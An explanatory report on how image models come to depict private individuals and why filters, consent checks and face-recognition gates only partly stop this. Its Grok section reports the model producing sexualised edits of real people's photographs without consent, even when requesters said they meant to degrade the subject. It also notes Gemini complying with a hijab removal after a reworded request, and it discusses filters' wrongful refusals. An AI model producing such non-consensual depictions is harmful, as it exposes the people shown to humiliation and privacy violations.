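# The technical limits of stopping image models from depicting private individuals

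## How can an image model come to depict a particular private person?

An image model is a machine learning system that produces pictures. A text-to-image generator works from a written request, while an image editor works from a request and an existing photograph. Many current systems do both. Either kind can depict a real person in a scene that never took place, and many of the people depicted are not famous. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) cites survey evidence that 15 percent of US high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school.

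A private individual here means a person who is not a public figure. Developers' training data contains few captioned photographs of them, and no provider has their face on a reference list. An output image depicts a person if people who know them would recognise them in it. Courts have used a similar test. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) reviews disputes over people's images dating back to a French ruling of 1858 and finds that judges had no objective list of features to rely on, so they had to ask whether viewers would take the picture for the person.

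Who runs the model also matters. A hosted model runs on its provider's machines, and people use it through a website or an API (an interface for other programs), so the provider can check inputs and outputs. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers set by training, and run or alter the model on their own computer.

### From noise to a picture

Most of today's image models are diffusion models or close relatives of them. During training, software takes a clean image $x$, picks a noise level $t$ and mixes in random static $\varepsilon$:

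$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $a_t$ falls from 1, which leaves the image clean, to 0, which leaves only static. The network $f$ receives the noisy image and predicts the static in it, and training adjusts the parameters to shrink the squared error $\|\varepsilon - f(x_t, t)\|^2$. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023), whose account this follows, describes such models as only image denoisers. To make a new picture, the program feeds the network pure static. The network predicts the static, the program removes part of it, and the loop repeats until an image remains, which takes four rounds in some fast models and 50 or more in others. Different starting static gives a different picture.

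A separate network, the text encoder, turns the request into a text embedding, which is a row of vectors, one for each word or fragment of a word (a token). In the notation of *Finding DoRI* (2025), the noise prediction becomes $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y)$, where $y$ is the text embedding. The noise estimate therefore depends on the words at every round. A name works the same way as any other word. If the training captions tied it to one face often enough, the static resolves into that face. Otherwise, the name still influences the picture through whatever it suggests about sex, age or origin.

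Current editors also accept a reference image, a photograph that the user supplies at the time of use to show the model whom or what to depict. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025), the developers' own account of an editor from Black Forest Labs, describes how the model uses one. An autoencoder compresses the photograph into tokens, and the system appends these to the tokens of the image being generated. The network then relates all the tokens through attention, an operation that updates each token with a weighted mix of the others' contents. This lets it edit the photograph or place its subject in a new scene. The same design can also generate images from text alone. (The FLUX models use flow matching, a variant of diffusion in which the network predicts the direction along a straight line between noise and image.) The person in the photograph need not have appeared in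 the training data, the model needs no retraining, and a large image takes three to five seconds.

Portrait generators often have a different layout, which Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) describe in *IREU*. An image encoder condenses the input photograph into an embedding that anchors the face, while the text embedding guides the rest of the scene. These generators also need only one photograph to depict a particular person.

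A photograph gives the model information about a person's identity that words do not. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (Ge, Gandikota and colleagues, 2026) traced how this information travels through FLUX.2, which processes text, reference image and output in a single attention stream. Blocking the direct path from photograph to output removed the person's identity in 76.7% of tasks, and blocking the path from photograph to text tokens removed it in 45.6%. The researchers also took text tokens from partway through an edit, after they had mixed with the photograph, and decoded them into pictures. These pictures always showed the reference colour and showed the reference style in 91.8% of cases. They never showed the exact person, although they sometimes showed general traits such as apparent race.

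The 45.6% does not fit well with the paper's remark that cutting the text side barely changes identity, and each of the two knockout figures for people is uncertain by up to ten points either way. But a further test supports the decoding result. When Ge and colleagues copied text tokens from one person's edit into another's, the identity transferred in 0.7% of 450 pairs. It seems safe to conclude that the text channel carries what language can describe, and that a specific face comes mostly from the pixels.

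Inpainting is an older kind of editing in which the user marks a region of a photograph and the model fills in only that region, guided by a text request and the surrounding pixels. If the marked region leaves out the person's face, the model doesn't have to reproduce a face, because the original pixels still identify the person.

### Putting a number on likeness

To study any of this at scale, researchers need a measure of whether two pictures show the same person. They use a face recognition network, which turns a cropped and aligned face into a face embedding: a list of numbers, 512 of them in a typical network, computed so that two photographs of one person give similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity,

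$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

which equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and lies near 0 when they have nothing in common. Ordinary photographs of one person can score well short of 1. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, counted two faces as the same person above 0.46, and the right cut-off differs from one network to the next.

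The measure also matches human judgment better for some groups' faces than for others. In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked crowd workers to rate how closely generated faces resembled real ones and compared the ratings with cosine similarity. The correlation was 0.74 for White faces, 0.44 for Black faces and 0.36 for Asian faces. Results based on face embeddings, including most of the numbers below, are therefore less reliable for some groups.

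### Five routes to a depiction

The easiest way to get an image model to depict a particular private person is to put their name in the prompt, and the user just needs to know how to spell it. This works only if the developer's training data linked that name to the person's face. The developer can also block names if the model is hosted.

A verbal description requires only that the model has learned from its training data what people generally look like. The user controls the description completely, but it produces only a type of person, someone of about the right age, build and hair colour. A list of protected names would not catch it, though Ge and colleagues' experiments show why it is a poor way to depict a particular stranger.

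To use a reference image, the user needs one usable photograph of the person and a model that accepts it. The provider of a hosted model receives the photograph and can inspect it, whereas with an open-weight model only the user sees it.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, here on photographs of the person. This is usually done through a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on file that leaves the base model unchanged. The user needs a small collection of photographs and either the model's parameters or a service that does the training. Whoever holds the parameters has control at first, but it then passes to whoever holds the add-on file, since anyone with a copy can generate images of the person without any photographs.

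Face-swapping software replaces the face in a finished image with one from another photograph and keeps the rest of the scene. The technique is older than today's generators. Bariach and colleagues trace the word "deepfake" to a Reddit user of that name who put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. Safeguards on the generator that made the original image may not catch a face swap, because the generator may have received only a harmless request for a scene with an anonymous adult, and its provider never handles the victim's face.

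### How far a name gets

Verma and colleagues tried to find how many training images of a person a model needs before it can imitate that person, a number they call the imitation threshold. The cleanest way to measure it would be to train a series of models from scratch, each with a different number of pictures of the same person. They estimated that this would cost about $10 million for a single well-photographed subject, so they looked for the threshold in existing models instead.

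Researchers chose 400 celebrities and 400 politicians whose image counts in the training data varied widely. To count each person's images, they searched the captions for the name and then ran face recognition on the matching pictures, because on average only about 60% of images whose captions mention a subject show it. They then generated 1,000 images per person, from five prompts with 200 random seeds each, and averaged the cosine similarity between the generated and real faces. Finally, they ordered the people by image count and used a change-detection algorithm to find the point where the average similarity jumps.

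In Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5, early versions of a widely used open-weight model, the jump came at 364 images for celebrities and 234 for politicians. In version 2.1, it came at 527 and 369. People with very few images scored near 0, and those with the most reached about 0.5. As a check, 15 volunteers rated pictures of 40 celebrities, half from each side of the threshold, and their ratings matched the threshold's prediction 82.5% of the time. The journal version, *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2025), covers a fourth model and a third dataset and gives an overall range of 200 to 700 images for people and art styles.

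These results are for models from the early 2020s, and the method wrongly treats every image of a person as equally instructive. Politicians probably have the lower threshold because about twice as many of their pictures show them alone. Cacee Cobb appears in 706 training images but is alone in only six, and the model rendered her badly. The 2024 paper's conclusion that models "cannot imitate" anything that appears fewer than 200 times is too strong, because the threshold marks a jump in an average and some individuals don't fit it. Most of these exceptions have an ordinary explanation. For example, the actress Thandiwe Newton had 172 images under that name and a similarity of 0.26, while her neighbours in the ranking had 0.01 and 0.04. She had a further 12,177 images as "Thandie", and the text encoder gives the two spellings almost the same embedding.

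The exact threshold hardly matters for a private individual, because someone with five or ten captioned photographs on a club website or in a local newspaper is far below any of these figures. Holiday photographs with no name in the caption do not help the model connect the person's name to their face, and group photographs probably help little.

In June 2026, Alper and colleagues reported similar findings in the closest thing to a follow-up, which used fame instead of image counts. They selected 1,269 people from the English Wikipedia, measured their fame by page views, and generated four pictures per name on each of four open models (two versions of Stable Diffusion XL and two of FLUX.1). Likeness rose with fame on all four models (correlations of 0.36 to 0.53). They also paired each real name with a similar invented one, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster, and tested whether a simple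 classifier could tell real names from invented ones by the generated faces alone. A model tends to produce the same face repeatedly for a name it has learned, but varied faces for an unfamiliar name.

Among the better-known half of the names, the classifier ranked a real name above an invented one 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. For the least-known tenth, it did so 41% to 56% of the time, which is roughly chance. Everyone in that tenth is still notable enough for a Wikipedia article, and most private individuals are less well known.

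Results from the same study suggest that newer models may be less able to depict even well-known people from their names alone. For the actress Casey Wilson, the Stable Diffusion XL models scored above 0.37 and the FLUX models below 0.07. Nobody outside FLUX's developer knows why, though users have speculated that the company rewrote the training captions or removed names from them. Alper and colleagues did not test the big hosted systems, whose training data are mostly undisclosed, so there is no comparable measurement for them. This analysis also would not apply to a hosted system that looked up photographs of a named person before drawing them, because it would be using the name to find a reference image.

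### Stored photographs and rare names

A model might also reproduce a private person's face because it has stored one particular photograph, which is different from learning what someone looks like. Nasr and colleagues illustrate the difference with Barack Obama. Stable Diffusion drew him recognisably, but they did not count the result as memorised because it was not a near-copy of any training image.

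"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models", from January 2023, is the classic demonstration that image models can copy their training images. The researchers took the 350,000 most-duplicated images in the training data of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated 500 pictures from each image's caption, 175 million in all. When at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical despite different starting noise, they suspected that the model had stored an image and compared the output with the original. A strict pixel measure confirmed 94 copies, and inspection by eye brought the total to 109. That is about one copy for every 3,200 captions, even though the researchers used the exact captions and chose the images most likely to be copied. Of the copies, 58% were photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject.

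Most of the copied pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. But Nasr and colleagues had searched among duplicates, so they could not conclude from this that rarer pictures are safe. They also tried to extract the 10,000 most unusual images in the Stable Diffusion data and got none. Imagen, a larger Google model, reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most-duplicated images and, of the 500 most unusual ones, three that occurred only once in the data. Those three matter most for private individuals, because they show that a model can reproduce a photograph that appears only once in its training data. Nasr and colleagues attribute Imagen's worse result to its greater capacity and its longer training on a smaller dataset.

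Later work suggests that exact copying has become less of a problem, but the evidence is incomplete. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that the amount of training after which copying begins grows in proportion to the number of training images, while the amount needed for good pictures stays constant. A developer with a very large dataset can therefore stop training well before copying begins. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, attribute the copying to how early versions padded short prompts. Stable Diffusion 1 filled them with repeats of the end-of-text marker, whose embedding summarises the whole caption, so a memorised caption acted on the picture dozens of times over. Version 2.1 happened to pad prompts differently, and near-exact copying largely went away. Kim and No add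 that nobody has yet examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX systematically for memorisation. Counts of exact copies also leave out what *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) describes as template memorisation, where the output follows a training picture closely but varies in the details.

So a private individual could be an exception if one photograph of them spread widely under the same caption, as a viral picture or a stock photograph does. An unusual name might also make someone an exception, because captions that mention it may all accompany the same face, whereas a common name appears with many. Kim and No cite earlier work in which highly specific captions were a major driver of memorisation. The argument is plausible, but none of these studies isolates rare names, and the coin-toss result for the least-known Wikipedia names suggests that the effect is small. It seems more likely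 that a private person with the same name as a celebrity, or nearly the same, will tend to be given the celebrity's face.

### Chance look-alikes

An image model still produces a face when prompted with a name it doesn't know. Alper and colleagues averaged the faces that Stable Diffusion XL generated for several such names and got a generic person of the sex, age and ethnicity that each name suggests. With enough generic faces in circulation, some will resemble a real person. That person's friends may recognise them in the picture, which would make it a depiction in the sense used here.

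Chance resemblance is still a separate problem, because no information about the person went into the model. The provider has no name to block, no photograph to inspect and nothing about the person to erase. Someone who wants a picture of a particular neighbour can't rely on chance either. They could keep generating images from a description and pick the closest, but none of the studies above measured how often that would fool anyone who knows the neighbour. Courts faced disputes over human lookalikes long before image models. Bariach and colleagues list Ariana Grande's 2019 suit against the retailer Forever 21 over a "strikingly similar" model, and an Israeli case about an actor who resembled George Clooney, in which the court found that a reasonable viewer would not confuse the two. In their reading, resemblance gives grounds for a dispute when it could confuse people and is intended to.

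### Where that leaves private individuals

Prompting with a private individual's name rarely produces their likeness, and a description produces only someone of the same general type. In the remaining routes, the user supplies the face, either through a reference image (including for inpainting and face swaps) or by fine-tuning the model. Neither route depends on what the developer put into the training data, so cleaning that data does little to prevent them.

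Model variants and reference images are both widely used to depict particular people. Hawkins and colleagues counted almost 35,000 publicly downloadable model variants built to produce identifiable people, with about 15 million downloads since November 2022. Of 2,000 variants they examined more closely, 96% targeted women. The subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. However, the count relies on a "Celebrity" tag, so it mostly reflects people with some public profile, and it misses models that users kept private or shared in closed groups. No one knows how many private individuals have had a model made of them. The use of reference images is even harder to count, because a user can supply a photograph and generate an image without publishing a model.

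The safeguards differ in which of these routes they can touch.

| Safeguard | How it works | Routes it can act on |
|---|---|---|
| Request filter | A hosted service refuses listed names or harmful content | Name, if listed; other hosted routes only where the content itself breaks a rule |
| Face recognition | A hosted service compares faces with a stored set of face embeddings | Reference image, fine-tuning and face swap, if hosted; also any hosted output |
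| Consent check | A hosted service asks for evidence that the person in the photograph agrees | Reference image, fine-tuning and face swap, if hosted |
| Concept erasure | The developer changes the model's parameters so that it no longer produces a chosen person | Name; reference image in some designs |
| Controls on fine-tuning and open weights | Developers and hosting sites restrict the training or sharing of models of real people | Fine-tuning |
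| Image cloaking | A person adds a faint perturbation to a photograph before posting it | Reference image and fine-tuning, for cloaked photographs only |
| Watermarks and provenance metadata | The generating system marks its output or attaches a signed record to it | Prevents none; can label the output of any route if the software applies the mark |

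## Can a hosted service refuse harmful requests about a person it does not recognise?

The large hosted services let users depict other people and accept photographs of them as ordinary input, but prohibit certain uses. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit non-consensual intimate content, harassment, defamation and the use of someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", which does not rule out an obvious cartoon of a neighbour. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers non-consensual intimate imagery, harassment and impersonation that aims to deceive. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids users to undress real people or sexualise their image in other ways, to impersonate them deceptively, or to show them in a false light.

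Meta's *How to create images and videos of yourself or others* explains how to put other people into generated pictures, subject to those people's permission settings. According to a company statement in Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026), the things Meta wants to prevent include violent, sexual or defamatory imagery of real people.

Some of the companies' written guidance is stricter. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) told users not to edit pictures of any real individual without explicit consent, and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page gives using someone's image without their consent as an example of misuse. A filter can enforce a rule about content, but a photograph doesn't show whether its subject has agreed, so checking consent is a separate safeguard.

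Such a rule can protect a private individual without identifying them. The filter only has to detect that the picture contains a real person and assess what the request would do to them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes an early example, a classifier that sorted uploads into three groups: no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult, or a photorealistic child. At launch, the service allowed edits to images of adults and refused edits to images of children, without needing names or stored faces.

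### Checks before and after generation

OpenAI has published a fairly detailed account of how it enforces its rules. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, a request has to pass several checks. A language model first compares it with the company's policies and can refuse before anything reaches the image generator. A second model, the "safety reasoning model", then examines the text and any uploaded photographs, and the system also considers what the two would amount to together. If nothing looks wrong, the generator produces a picture, and the safety model inspects the result before the user sees it. (The system also watermarks its pictures.)

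OpenAI tested this with prompts it had designed to produce prohibited pictures, and sorted the outcomes automatically. The table gives the results for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of two models in the release, alongside the previous version's failure rate. The other new model, Flare, had an overall failure rate of 1.41%.

| Type of prompt | Harmless image produced | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Unsafe image shown by Images 2.0 |
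|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| "Other", including compromising depictions of real people | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 2.08% |

None of the drops in the failure rate is statistically significant. The card gives no sample sizes, but all the percentages for sexual prompts fit a sample of 193 or a multiple of it. If the sample was 193, the 0.52% failure rate represents a single picture, and the true rate could be almost 3%.

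The 1.09% figure doesn't measure how many ChatGPT pictures are harmful overall because, as OpenAI points out, its test prompts are far more hostile than normal traffic. It also doesn't measure a determined person's chance of success, since the test set was fixed and a person can change a request after a refusal. The labels also come from an automated grader, which makes mistakes.

The bigger problem for private individuals is that the grader looked for breaches of policy, so a convincing picture of a real woman at a party she never attended would count as harmless if it broke no rule. The "other" category also combines compromising depictions of real people with religious satire, attempts to talk the system out of its rules, and several other things. There is no separate rate for real people or for private individuals.

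OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) is more informative because it gives counts and separates how often the model generates a prohibited picture from how often the checks catch it. In standard mode, 3,112 adversarial prompts led to 685 prohibited pictures (22.0%), and the checks caught 658 of them, missing 3.9%. In a slower "thinking" mode, the model more often turned a bad request into an acceptable picture, so only 6.7% of its outputs broke the rules, but the checks missed 12.5% of those violations. The rate of undetected violations was therefore almost the same in both modes, at 0.87% of attempts in standard mode and 0.84% in thinking mode.

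The September card gives a failure rate of 1.64% for Images 2.0, almost double the April figure for standard mode. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but it presumably changed the prompts or the grading. Small differences between such percentages therefore mean little unless both percentages come from the same test.

### How a small failure rate adds up

Suppose that each attempt to get a prohibited picture succeeds with probability $p$ and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

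$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.0109$, the probability of at least one success is 10% after 10 attempts, 50% after 64 and 67% after 100. At the "other" category's rate of 1.64%, it is 81% after 100 attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, because a filter tends to treat the same request the same way each time. In the extreme case, 1.09% of prompts would always get through and the rest never would, so sending one prompt a hundred times would work no better than sending it once. A person who learned from each refusal could do better than the formula predicts, or worse if the provider noticed the pattern and suspended their account.

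Multiplying the miss rates of separate checks also assumes that the checks miss pictures independently. In the April test of standard mode, pictures that one check missed were somewhat more likely to get past the other. The prompt check caught 77% of all the prohibited pictures but only 69% (60 of 87) of those the image check had missed.

If people made a million deliberate attempts similar to OpenAI's test prompts, the expected number ending in an unsafe picture would be about 10,900, whether or not the attempts were independent.

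### Grok

A service can also do far worse than this. In the summer of 2025, xAI introduced an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content (Euronews, *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, 2026). By early January 2026, X users were asking Grok to put women from ordinary photographs into bikinis or lingerie. The news summary *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that users generated tens of thousands of sexualised images and targeted private individuals as well as public figures.

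xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying users while leaving it free in the standalone Grok app, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). A few days later, on 14 January, it announced that it had blocked the Grok account on X from editing real people into revealing clothing, as Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes the investigations that followed. European regulators asked whether the company had processed people's photographs lawfully, and not only whether it had moderated offensive content.

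Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women, then tested Grok by uploading fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asking for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They invented stories in which the subject was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented. Reuters published the investigation on 3 February as *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, and the Irish Examiner carried it as *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

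Between 14 and 16 January, Grok fulfilled 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the pictures to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January, Grok fulfilled 29 of 43 requests. The fall from 82% to 67% could easily be chance with batches this small, and xAI didn't say whether it had changed anything in between. Grok described a request as inappropriate only seven times. In the other unsuccessful cases, it gave no answer or a generic error, or drew somebody else. The reporters did not test requests for full nudity or explicit sex acts.

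ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined all the identical or near-identical requests that the reporters gave them, and none of these services had to recognise the reporters to do so. Grok's failure to refuse was therefore not due to a technical limit of image models. However, these requests were unusually easy to refuse, because the reporters openly said that the subject had not agreed. Reuters did not report how the other services would have handled the same edits without that admission.

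Later checks on Grok have been patchy. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes a test by a reporter at The Verge, who uploaded photographs of himself and found that Grok still removed his clothing. On the website, he didn't even need an account. In June, WIRED found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's site, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). That finding is about what the site was still hosting, and the pictures may have been old.

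The Guardian tested Grok again for an article of 1 October, summarised in SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026). Grok refused to remove a woman's dress, but offered a "less explicit version" in which the dress might become underwear. Doing this to a photograph of a real woman would have violated the company's own policy. None of these checks repeated Reuters' requests, so there is no newer figure to compare with 29 out of 43. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports that two state attorneys general are suing several of Musk's companies.

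### What the filters respond to

A filter that screens the text of requests carefully may still take little account of the photographs. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 660 images, half of them safe and half unsafe, from 11 categories of risk such as violence, harassment and sexual content. They paired every image with the same nine instructions. Three were neutral (adjusting the brightness, for example), three were requests to obscure or soften something sensitive, and three were openly harmful. Because the instructions were the same for every image, any difference in how a system treated safe and unsafe images had to come from the images.

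The researchers sent all 5,940 combinations to four editors: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini, Alibaba's hosted Qwen editor and the downloadable Qwen model behind it. A harmless edit here means a neutral edit of a safe image or a protective edit of any image.

| System | Harmful instructions blocked | Neutral edits of unsafe images blocked | Harmless edits blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
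| Gemini | 87.1% | 24.2% | 14.0% |
| GPT Image | 81.6% | 22.4% | 11.5% |
| Qwen, hosted | 7.2% | 12.0% | 4.7% |
| Qwen, downloaded | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the instruction was harmful, the image made almost no difference to the decision. Gemini allowed 13.1% of these edits on safe images and 12.7% on unsafe ones. But the exact wording mattered a lot. GPT Image blocked one of the three harmful instructions every time and allowed another a third of the time, even though OpenAI's moderation tool gave the two texts identical risk scores. Yang and colleagues suspect that certain keywords trigger refusals.

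The researchers acknowledge that it is debatable whether a neutral edit of an unsafe image should be refused. Brightening a violent photograph doesn't create new violence. The 24.2% and 22.4% figures are therefore better evidence of how little the image affects the systems' decisions than of how much harm the systems allow.

The systems were much more sensitive to sexual images, probably because nudity detectors have existed for years. GPT Image allowed 60.4% of edits on the safe images in that category and 14.8% on the unsafe ones. This sensitivity offers limited protection against nudification (editing a photograph of a clothed person so that they appear undressed), because the starting photograph contains no nudity for an input check to detect. The service has to identify the edit from the instruction or the finished picture.

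A smaller experiment in the same paper repeated the test with 200 everyday photographs that had no connection to any risk category. This is closer to the situation of a private individual, since most photographs of private people are ordinary. Gemini blocked 88.8% of the harmful instructions, about the same share as before, but GPT Image blocked only 68.5%. The ordinary photographs seem to have made GPT Image less likely to block a harmful request.

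These results are for older models, and the benchmark has no category for private people. It also records only whether a system returned an edited picture, so some of those pictures may have been harmless. OpenAI's newer system examines the photograph and the request together, which is the right response to this weakness, but Yang and colleagues did not test that system.

### The cost in refused portraits

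Blocking more requests would also frustrate the many people whose requests are harmless. Gemini and GPT Image each refused about a fifth of the protective edits on unsafe images. One of the three protective instructions asked the editor to blur private or identifying details, so a safety filter could stop a user from hiding someone's identity.

Wrongful refusals were rarer on everyday photographs, at 3.6% for Gemini and 0.7% for GPT Image. Yang and colleagues compare these rates with the 14.0% and 11.5% in the table, which exaggerates the difference because only the higher figures include protective edits of unsafe images. For safe images alone, the paper's data give about 10.9% and 7.0%. Even so, a picture's themes clearly affect how often a system refuses a harmless edit.

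OpenAI's 2025 addendum gives the clearest view of the trade-off between safety and wrongful refusals. In tests based on conversations from outside testers, the company's text and image filters achieved a safety score of 95.5%. Letting the chat model refuse requests as well raised this to 97.1%, but lowered the score for avoiding wrongful refusals much more, from 94.1% to 85.6%. The complete system did much better on text prompts that reflected real use, with a wrongful refusal rate of only 0.7%.

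The age classifier caused problems for portraits in particular. In OpenAI's test, it did not label 22% of photorealistic images of adults as "adult". The company had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children, so some young-looking adults would have been unable to edit their own photographs. This may have been sensible, because mistaking a child for an adult would be much worse.

Neither source gives a wrongful refusal rate for ordinary portraits, and the Images 2.5 card has no wrongful refusal figures at all. Even a low rate can mean many wrongful refusals on a large service. If one portrait edit in a thousand were harmful (a made-up number), a million edits would include 1,000 harmful ones, and wrongly refusing 0.7% of the rest would block about 7,000 legitimate requests. A provider that doubled its filter's sensitivity to catch a few more of the 1,000 would have thousands more complaints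 to handle.

### Harmless requests and harmful pictures

In the Guardian's main test in October, a reporter gave several assistants a picture of a fictional woman in a hijab and asked them to remove the hijab. ChatGPT and Grok did. Gemini initially refused, on the grounds that it couldn't remove clothing or head coverings without the person's consent, but complied after the reporter reworded the request. ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit.

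ChatGPT wrote that it refused to remove the dress because this would expose the body, whereas removing a hijab changes a head covering. This is a reasonable description of a nudity rule, and the filter seems to have worked as intended. But exposing the hair of someone who wears a hijab can seriously violate their privacy or religious practice, as ChatGPT itself later wrote.

Many other edits are harmless for most people but damaging for a few. A picture of a man holding a beer looks ordinary to a stranger, but it could upset his family if he is a recovering alcoholic. A picture of two colleagues embracing could end a marriage. The rules against defamation and false light might cover both pictures, but a filter could apply them only if it knew facts about these people's lives that are in neither the photograph nor the request.

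People can complain about a picture only after it has been made. Meta lets people delete pictures that other users have made of them through its likeness feature. Google accepts complaints about AI content that uses a person's likeness, but takedown requests have to go through a separate channel. People who don't know a picture exists can't complain about it, and by the time they find out, a copy sent privately to an employer or a group of classmates may already have harmed them.

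Services also have to rely on what users tell them. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*, the company's video tool accepts photographs of family and friends once the user attests that those people have consented. Reuters' reporters made their bad intentions obvious, which real abusers have no reason to do. A user with permission and a user without it can upload the same photograph and type the same harmless request, and a filter that receives only the photograph and the request has to give both users the same answer.

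## Can face recognition pick out the people who must not be depicted?

A service could keep a list of people who object to being depicted and use face recognition to check every picture against it, instead of relying on the user's request. Video platforms already do something similar for people who sign up.

### From a face to a refusal

Such a gate first finds each face in the uploaded photograph, then crops and straightens it. A recognition network computes the face embedding, and the gate compares it with a gallery of stored embeddings of everyone the service must not depict. If the best similarity score is above a threshold, the service refuses the request.

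The service can repeat these steps on the finished picture before showing it to the user. This matters when the face comes from a name the model has learned or from a fine-tuned model, because there may be no uploaded photograph to inspect.

Phones use the same technology for an easier task, one-to-one verification, which compares the face in front of the camera only with the owner's. Apple puts the chance that a random stranger can unlock someone's phone at about one in a million. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) cites this figure in an overview of testing at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The figure is a false match rate, the share of comparisons between two different people that a system wrongly reports as a match.

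A gate has to perform open-set search, which means comparing each face with everyone in the gallery when the person usually isn't there. Police also search large galleries, but they can investigate each person on a ranked list of candidates. A gate that handles millions of pictures has to accept or reject each match automatically, so its results depend on the threshold for declaring a match.

### Who would be in the gallery

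A provider can assemble a gallery of politicians and film stars from press photographs. No such collection exists for private individuals, so face recognition can protect them only if they submit photographs of their faces and the provider stores the resulting embeddings, creating a biometric database of the people whose privacy it wants to protect.

If a million people joined an opt-out list, it would cover about 0.012% of the world's 8.3 billion people. People who have already had trouble with deepfakes have the most reason to join, so the list would not be a random sample. But someone who first hears of the list after a former partner has made a picture of them would join too late to prevent that picture.

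A longer list would cover more people, but it would also cause more mistakes.

### A small error rate and a large gallery

Let $f$ be the false match rate and $N$ the number of people in the gallery. A face that belongs to nobody in the gallery gets through only if none of the $N$ comparisons gives a false match. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of a wrongful block is

$$1-(1-f)^N$$

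When $Nf$ is much smaller than 1, this is close to $Nf$, so a gallery ten times as large produces about ten times as many wrongful blocks. Grother gives the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and a false match rate of one in a million. If 10,000 people visit in a day, the system will wrongly flag about five of them, few enough for the staff to handle.

An image service with a million people in its gallery would have a much bigger problem. The last column of the table assumes that the service checks 10 million faces a day, almost all of which belong to people outside the gallery.

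| False match rate | Chance of wrongly blocking a face | Wrongful blocks per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 63% | 6.3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | 950,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.0% | 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 10,000 |

A rate that is good enough for a phone would therefore make the service unusable. At a rate of one in a billion, the gate looks more reasonable, but most of its refusals could still be mistakes. If the 10 million faces were a random sample of humanity, only about 1,200 would belong to people on the list, and the gate would block roughly eight strangers for each of them. The true ratio might be lower, because people who join the list are probably depicted more often than average. But some of the correct matches would be enrolled people trying to edit their own portraits.

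The mistakes would also affect the same people repeatedly. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes false matches mainly to anatomical similarity, which causes them even in pristine photographs. A person who resembles someone in the gallery could therefore have trouble with every portrait they upload. If each of 100 million users had a 0.1% chance of a false match, about 100,000 might be unable to edit pictures of themselves, while the rest would notice no problem.

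Even a gallery enlarged to 100 million people would cover only 1.2% of the world's population. The chance of a wrongful block would be 9.5%, even at a false match rate of one in a billion. The formula doesn't fit every system. Grother notes that some algorithms keep their false alarm rate roughly constant as the gallery grows. For the others, the usual remedy is to raise the threshold.

### What a stricter threshold costs

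Raising the threshold reduces wrongful blocks, but the gate then misses more of the people it should protect. Grother shows this in a test that searched a gallery of 1.6 million people for travellers who had enrolled years earlier. For men who enrolled between the ages of 21 and 30 and returned ten years later, the Trueface algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.9% of searches. With a threshold that kept false alarms to 0.1% among men aged 30 to 45, it missed 4.9%. For women in the same age group, the miss rate rose from 2.1% to 7.7%.

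The lower figures are no use for deciding whom to block, because they come from searches without a threshold. Such a search returns a candidate for every face, so the service would have to block everyone.

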